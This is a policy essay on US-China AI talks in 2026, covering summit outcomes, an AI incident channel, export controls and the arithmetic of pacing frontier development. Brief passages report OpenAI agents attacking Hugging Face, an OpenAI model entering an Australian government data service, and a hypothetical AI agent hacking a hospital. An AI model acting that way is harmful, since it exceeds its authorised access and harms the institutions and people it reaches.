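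Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On 19 May, the Chinese government announced that he and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue between their governments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the plan, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a conservative assessment, found few major new deals of any kind. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would deliver.

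Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the meeting because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, Asia Times (2026) reports.

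Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York just before Xi's state visit in September. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi's priorities for the week included looser controls on chips.

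On 24 September, hours before Xi spoke at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that he said during their talks that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. For China, this would presumably include buying American chips.

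Both governments announced the incident channel that the United States had proposed, but neither announced any easing of chip controls. A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, had complained that the May talks led to no signatures and no chip shipments. That was fair at the time, but the May talks did lead to the September meeting, which produced the agreement on a channel.

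### Two texts from one summit

The US and Chinese governments published separate lists of results. The table compares the White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

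| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
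| Nuclear arms control | Trump called for talks with Russia and China | Not mentioned |
| Military crises | Not mentioned in the reprint | Memorandum on communication to follow "as soon as possible" |

Both governments report the same core commitments, which matters more than the differences between their accounts. Each has told its own public that it will talk about AI risks and set up a channel, so neither can easily claim later that the other invented the agreement.

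The disagreement over terminology could cause trouble, even though it looks silly. Mint quotes Beijing as saying it "respects the US side's wording", which falls short of adopting it. If a later American president went back to the usual meaning of "super intelligence", the American text might no longer cover an ordinary AI agent that hacked into a hospital.

Both texts also leave out what counts as an incident, which office will receive warnings and when the channel will open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that nobody knew what would trigger a warning or what it would contain. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the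 channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen and the November session

Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, whose purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. There are three differing accounts of what they agreed about AI, and only one is an official written text.

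The written summary is Chinese. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Global Times attributes the line about human control of AI to Xi, as a statement of what the countries should do. The summary also contains a general pledge of more cooperation, but nothing specific about weapons.

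Bessent's spoken account is more precise. On 20 November he told CNBC that both presidents wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump described something broader to reporters the same day, saying that super intelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU reports that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

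CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted just after the summit that the White House had not published its own summary. When VOA checked the following week, the military understanding was still missing from every written statement. Bessent's account is consistent with Xi's general call for human control, and it was specific enough that he was probably reporting a real conversation. But American officials can't hold the Chinese military to a sentence that appears only in an American television interview. The November 2024 promise is narrower but much more solid, because both governments wrote it down.

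The dialogue session promised in the September texts was separate from the meeting in Shenzhen. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the session would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred him to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Taiwan's United Daily News later reported that the two sides had confirmed a date of 27 November, eight days after the summit, and had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online.

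A separate session was planned for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Until one of the governments gives an account of the meeting, it is safest to treat it only as scheduled. The date is the only one in either text, so the dialogue has kept to its timetable only if officials met that day.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 4 December Trump told reporters that China would be represented there, and Enikos' *G20*, a Greek report citing the Associated Press, says he expects another private meeting with Xi. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that Xi will attend in person. A written version of the military understanding would be the most useful result the two could produce there, since they already seem to agree on its substance.

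### Relief from export controls

Critics of the talks say China mainly wants chips. After the Beijing summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argued that Xi wanted to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The Geneva meeting and Xi's requests in September support this. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times after Shenzhen that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls".

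But Washington tightened the rules on rented computing three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and no American official has publicly offered to loosen them in return for progress on AI safety. Nvidia won the chip concessions of 2025 after lobbying and trade negotiations, when there was no official AI dialogue.

The risk may still be growing, because the same two men lead the AI dialogue and the trade talks. United Daily News reports that officials were preparing the November session within the trade consultation mechanism. This overlap gives the dialogue powerful sponsors, but it also makes it very easy for either side to trade an AI safety promise for a tariff or a shipment of magnets. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to export controls among the issues the two governments need to settle. A simple rule would help, such as leaving chip licences off the agenda and telling the Chinese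 delegation in advance.

### Silent hotlines and vague promises

China has a poor record of responding to US calls in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. This refusal and the suspension of contacts in 2022 suggest that Chinese leaders sometimes treat communication as a favour they can withdraw to show displeasure.

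An AI channel might fare better, because Beijing would often want the information. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, for example, Beijing would want to know how to stop it. During the balloon incident, by contrast, China had no use for anything the Pentagon could tell it. The channel would be least reliable when a Chinese agent had attacked an American target, because Beijing would have to admit it. The military memorandum promised in September will be an early test, because it concerns the kind of contact that Beijing has cut off before.

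The complaint about vague pledges is harder to answer. Almost any government can accept the phrase "human control." Roytburg points out that Xi's version closely followed speeches at the United Nations Security Council the day before, where the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister both called for human control. Most pledges since Bletchley are worded so vaguely that nobody could break them, which makes them worth very little.

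Supporters reply that negotiations have to begin with modest steps. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process of at least one to two years. That process might lead to technical exchanges on testing and small confidence-building measures on cybersecurity and biological misuse, rather than a treaty. CBS News cites analysts who thought the September summit was useful because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

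The meetings have become more frequent. Biden and Xi's agreement at Woodside led to a session after six months. Trump and Xi's agreement in Beijing led to one after four months, and the next was due two months later. But the most precise written promise still dates from 2024.

### What the talks might give away

Some critics fear that American experts will reveal how to test or improve advanced models. There is little sign of this so far, because the published results contain no technical information. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods would be the first real chance to see whether the critics are right.

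China has already gained some status. Its official statements describe China and the United States as the "two leading AI powers", and Berkowitz observes that the September pact acknowledges China as serious competition. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Trump had raised Xi's international stature to "unprecedented heights" in Shenzhen. He also thought that Trump badly needed a success after his party's midterm losses, so each leader flattered the other.

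This is a drawback, but probably a small one. China's models are six or seven months behind the American ones whether or not Trump meets Xi, and other governments can see that for themselves. Pretending that China doesn't matter would also make it impossible to discuss accidents with the only other country that trains many of the most capable models.

### Who can speak for Washington

American negotiators may also be unable to deliver what they promise. In September, Bessent proposed an incident channel while Trump rejected new guardrails, but in November Trump announced guardrails himself. At the Shenzhen summit, VOA reports, he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". A Chinese official could reasonably wonder which of these positions would last.

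Bessent, a cabinet member, has more authority than the Americans who went to Geneva, but he doesn't run the government's AI testing office and can't order companies to report incidents. Asia Society describes the present arrangements as fragmented and argues that each country needs institutions that can define thresholds, evaluate models and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement.

Domestic politics could make matters worse. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this leaves Trump less room to deliver on his promises. The incident channel probably needs no new law, but requiring American companies to report to it might need one. A Congress that wants tighter rules on AI could well pass one even while opposing concessions to China.

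He Lifeng has a clearer mandate from Xi, as far as outsiders can tell. But his field is trade, so he too would need engineers with him. If Washington sends technicians while Beijing sends trade officials, or the other way round, the two sides will repeat the mistake Brookings thinks they made in Geneva.

### Chinese complaints

Beijing's main complaint is that Washington restricts Chinese AI while asking for help with AI safety. Beijing thinks a partner who wanted to build trust would at least have delayed the November chip rule until after the summit. American officials can reply that the two issues are separate and that China also keeps its mineral controls ready for use. Both replies are fair, but the rule's timing gave Chinese officials who suspect a trap another reason for suspicion.

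China also objects to American efforts to build a group of friendly countries around AI. On 16 November a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles" around it, according to China News Service. Beijing is also building groups of its own, which weakens its complaint.

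Beijing could fairly add that Washington has been slow to put its agreements in writing. China announced the dialogue in May before the White House did, and it published a summary of the Shenzhen meeting while journalists were still waiting for an American one. This is careless for a government that accuses China of breaking its word, because it leaves Beijing to write the official record. The Chinese summary omits the military promise that Bessent considered one of the trip's main achievements.

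### The United Nations and the AI summits

China has long said that the United Nations should be the main place to discuss AI, and for a while Washington went along with this. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither is binding, and each government supported the other's text because doing so committed it to almost nothing.

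The international AI summits that began at Bletchley have helped researchers and officials meet and encouraged companies to publish safety policies, but they have not produced any rule that both Washington and Beijing must follow. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but didn't sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

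Under Trump, the United States has become openly hostile to global regulation. In September 2026, he told the General Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's promises and set up a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

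People at the meeting wanted different kinds of safety. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards in closed American models blocked his team from using them for defence. His team used an open Chinese model instead. He considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls.

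China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracies. Beijing presents the organization to poorer countries as a way to share AI rather than depend on a few American companies. It could spread useful safety practices, especially among countries that use Chinese open-weight models. But without the United States or its main allies, it can't set limits for the companies that build most frontier models, and its members may care more about access to AI than about testing it.

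### What a larger table gains and loses

Including more countries would help because AI accidents can affect countries other than the United States and China. In June, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government data service, and Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. Wider talks could also include the countries that host rented data centres, and Britain, whose AI Security Institute has more experience testing other countries' models than most governments do. These talks would still exist if Beijing cut off contact with Washington.

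Larger talks also give other countries some say over a technology that affects them. Many governments would see a rule written only by the two leading powers as a way to preserve those powers' dominance. They would have little reason to enforce it against companies on their own territory.

A precise agreement is much harder to reach with more participants. Every government involved can weaken the text, and many have their own demands about chips, trade or development aid. Secrets are also harder to protect. It is reasonable to warn a country about a weak point in the network of one of its hospitals, but reckless to send that warning to all 193 members of the United Nations.

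The United States and China can better handle warnings about particular incidents and promises about weapons between themselves, or with whichever country is affected. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons, common definitions and basic testing standards would benefit from a larger group of countries, because a terrorist can download a model anywhere. Even on these issues, the United Nations can't get around the rivalry, because the United States and China can each veto any binding measure in the Security Council.

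## Whether to build the lead first or talk first

An American government that wants both an AI lead over China and an agreement with it has to decide how much of a lead to build before starting talks. Some advocates expect China to concede more once it is further behind. Others think the US will never feel far enough ahead to start, or that China won't bargain with a country that is trying to hold it back.

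### The case for a lead first

Anthropic wrote in its 2028 paper that the prospects for engagement with China are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The company supports talks between experts in the meantime, but it treats a lead as a precondition for getting good terms from authoritarian governments. One reason, according to former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, is that Beijing has little interest in a deal while it believes it can catch up, because limits would take away its chance of winning.

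Another reason concerns what American companies can afford to do at home. In his September essay on pacing, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the access of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which needs government help because the law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This last step has four levels, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

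Amodei wrote that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order. But he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but says today's models are a gold mine for such research. If he is right that a delay is worth more when models are more capable, a government should choose carefully when to use its lead, because it can use each month of it only once.

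### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction p of its normal speed, while the rival continues at full speed. Each month, the rival makes one month's progress and the leader makes p months' progress, so the lead shrinks by 1 − p months.

time until the lead is gone = L ÷ (1 − p)

If a leader with an eight-month lead slows to half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the lead lasts 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 months. The leader makes eight months of ordinary progress in that time, so its progress is delayed by eight months. If it slows only to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 32 months, but the delay is still eight months because the leader can fall back only by as much as it was ahead.

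Amodei's limit is that strict only if the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If the leader moves at speed p and the rival at speed r, a lead of L months lasts L ÷ (r − p) months, and the delay is that time multiplied by 1 − p. The table again assumes an eight-month lead and a leader moving at half speed.

| What the rival does | Rival's speed | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
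| Continues as before | 1.0 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Slows because it has less to copy | 0.8 | 27 months | 13 months |
| Speeds up by automating its research | 1.5 | 8 months | 4 months |

ChinaTalk makes a good case for something like the second row, though nobody has measured the 0.8. It compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Chinese labs distil American models, use methods that American labs have already proven, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs lose some of this help. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing the lead and without an agreement with China. It also adds about two months to the usual estimate of the lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. Eight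 months is therefore a reasonable figure for L.

Success against distillation would change this calculation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the reduction lasts, the American lead should grow, but Chinese labs would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

The third row is the main danger for anyone who wants to slow down. Amodei calls AI's growing role in its own development recursive self-improvement. If American labs restrained it and Chinese labs didn't, the American lead could disappear in months. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) says that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but that they have little computing power and think a take-off is far away. Chip controls therefore help a slowdown most if they keep China out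 of the third row.

### How large a lead is enough

The formula can also give the lead a government needs for the delay it wants. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment. Against a rival at full speed, that requires a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is the lead Anthropic asks for. If the leader runs at half speed and the rival slows to 0.8 of full speed, a lead of about seven months is enough for one year of delay, and about 14 months is enough for two.

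These leads would be used up by the end of the delay. A government that also wants three months in reserve, to repair software before China has equally good hacking tools, has to add three months to each figure. Today's lead could then allow a delay of about eight months in the better case and five in the worse one, which is useful but well short of what Amodei wants.

A slowdown might also shrink America's lead less than a straight cut in speed would. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's 16-fold advantage in computing would by itself give it a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American labs gave up half their computing while supply in both countries kept growing at the same rate, they would lose about three months once rather than every year. The loss could grow, though, if fewer experiments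 meant fewer discoveries.

Qian doubts that any such number will satisfy Washington. On a visit there, she heard several people say that the United States should tighten export controls and stop distillation so that it could be comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Measured lags barely change, yet Americans keep finding new signs that China is about to win, because they mistake its ambitions for achievements, its resources for capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

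Her evidence is a set of conversations and policies, so it can't prove that no lead would ever be enough. But the advocates' own words support her. Neither Jake Sullivan's 2022 formula nor Amodei's 2026 one includes a number for the size of the lead. Advocates also treat Chinese progress as a reason for more controls. When DeepSeek's releases caused alarm in early 2025, Amodei wrote that they made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as ChinaTalk quotes him. But advocates also treat a large gap as proof that controls work and should continue.

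Washington could answer Qian by stating in advance how large a lead is enough. For example, it could say that once the lag measured by Epoch AI had averaged ten months over a year, it would require longer testing of American models. Chinese labs could hold back releases to lengthen the measured lag, and a president could still ignore the target. But without a public target, nobody can tell when a lead-first policy is meant to move on to talks or a slowdown.

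### What Amodei changed in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's (2026) third step is to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praises the White House for setting up the incident hotline. His position is a little closer than Anthropic's May paper to building the lead and talking at the same time, but he offers China nothing in return. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

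InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists the same restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment, remote computing and distillation that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had already called for. Amodei names three bills he wants Congress to pass, and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists them as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

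Most of the essay is about American law. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training of a model that is too capable for its safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei now prefers this to a cap on computing, which he had also suggested in September. Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. Anthropic has started with a 14-day waiting period.

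The waiting period would slow American progress, but the US could keep its lead for some time. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build, and work on it can't start until the previous generation has finished waiting. An extra two or three months per generation would cut progress to between 67 and 75 per cent of normal speed. An eight-month lead would then last 24 to 32 months, even against a rival moving at full speed. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

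### Does slowing down help China?

President Trump objects that pacing would give away the American lead. According to 80,000 Hours, his former AI adviser David Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, adds that Amodei's law would bind only American labs, while Chinese labs have released new flagship models almost every month this year.

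Sacks is right that a month of lead is valuable, but not every safety rule shortens the lead by that much. If a rule slowed American labs by a tenth and China didn't slow at all, a lead of six to nine months would last 60 to 90 months. Washington would have years to see the gap closing and change the rule. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a long slowdown to half speed, or against one that the government couldn't easily reverse. Amodei accepts this part of the objection, since he would never slow down by more than the lead.

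Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that would make a few months matter even less. On this account, Beijing accepts being a year or two behind in models and plans to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. If so, an American slowdown wouldn't give China what it mainly wants. But a bigger American lead wouldn't put much pressure on Beijing either, which weakens the case for building a lead to bargain with.

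Other critics think Amodei would slow AI far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports most of the plan but worries that companies could meet its requirements without becoming safer. He also thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei says. He wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether China is Amodei's main reason for rejecting a pause or one of several.

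The proposals have had a mixed reception in the industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express points out that none of them named a rate of progress, so their endorsements committed them to nothing. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the second essay. Hours after it appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they did not say who would enforce the limits.

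### Would China bargain while America contains it?

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

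Beijing would probably have rejected almost any American plan to slow AI that also kept the chip controls, but the complaint is still reasonable. Amodei asks China to coordinate with a country that would go on denying it chips, and a Chinese official could easily conclude that pacing is another form of containment. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had warned of this before the September talks. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. Governments often negotiate with countries they have insulted, so the chip controls are probably the bigger obstacle.

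Chan argues instead that China lacks interest because its leaders don't think a crisis is near and so see no reason to slow down. Its companies are trying to go faster to close the gap. The leaders see no crisis partly because China lacks the chips to come close to one. If Chan is right, containment weakens one of China's motives for accepting limits, though it also makes a Chinese breakthrough less likely.

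A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two competitors. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but not if it has fewer chips. This is only a model, but it suggests that evidence about accidents could do more to persuade China than another restriction. The New Indian Express criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

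McGuire's point conflicts with these objections. A China that is close behind may refuse limits because it hopes to win. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and a larger US lead makes every deal look more like that. Cold War history supports Salib's argument, since the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei himself takes as a model, produced limits only when the two sides were at rough parity. This is only one precedent, from a contest in which neither side expected to pull far ahead again, but it is some evidence against the idea that the best time to reach an agreement is when one side has a big lead.

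### Three ways to order the policies

The table sets out the three main possibilities.

| Order | What speaks for it | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, then talks | China has less hope of winning, and American labs have more time for safety | The lag stops growing despite new controls, or it grows and nobody in Washington will start talking or slow down |
| Both at once | Accidents can happen at any time, and modest agreements need little trust | Sessions lapse after each new control, or Washington delays controls to protect a meeting |
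| Controls traded for commitments | China gets a reason to accept limits that it would otherwise refuse | Chips move before inspectors do, or each session opens with a new Chinese price |

The biggest practical problem with waiting for a lead is that the tools for checking an agreement need years of work. If Washington waited until 2028 to see whether it had a lead of 12 to 24 months, and only then started working with China on verification, meters inside chips wouldn't be in wide use until well into the 2030s, and by then the lead might be gone. Waiting makes more sense for a binding limit on training than for a hotline, which is useful whatever the size of the lead.

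The United States now does roughly both at once, building its lead while talking to China. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. These steps would make a slowdown easier to agree on later without committing Washington to one. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build this kind of capacity. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, would go further. His *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with the help of GPT-6 Astra, calls for officials to meet every quarter in a neutral country, with working groups in between. Neither government would have to give up its security policies, but Bishop doubts that the politics allow such a dialogue.

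This approach works best for risks that both countries already fear and does much less for a mutual slowdown. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too, and that a dialogue that leaves all the controls in place gives China no new reason to accept constraints.

Salib wants Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI, then give up the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. Such a deal could be worth more than a larger lead. Suppose Washington relaxed some chip controls, which cut the American lead from eight months to six, and in return China slowed to 0.6 of its normal speed while American labs ran at half speed. The lead would last 60 months, and running at half speed for that long would delay American AI by 30 months. If China took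 the chips and carried on at full speed, the delay would be six months instead of the eight that Washington could have had without a deal. These numbers are invented, and the six-month figure holds only if Washington notices the cheating before the lead is gone.

The Korea Times article rejects any package deal, arguing that existential risks should never become bargaining chips. It would prefer that each government learn what the other fears and how the other is responding. This is sound advice for accident warnings and nuclear weapons, since neither government should have to make concessions for protection that both need. A limit on training is different because it would require China to give up something it wants, and Beijing seems unlikely to agree without getting something in return.

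If Washington does trade, it should offer things that it can take back. It can't recall a chip once it is in Shenzhen. If Chinese customers instead rent computing from a data centre in Malaysia, Washington can cut off their access by refusing to renew the data centre's licence to serve them. Rented computing is therefore a better offer than the H200, which Beijing hasn't wanted its companies to buy. The November rule allows case-by-case approval, so officials could license a fixed amount of rented computing for three months at a time and renew it only if inspectors had seen what the agreement promised. Washington should offer chipmaking machines last, if at all, because they stay in use years longer than chips.
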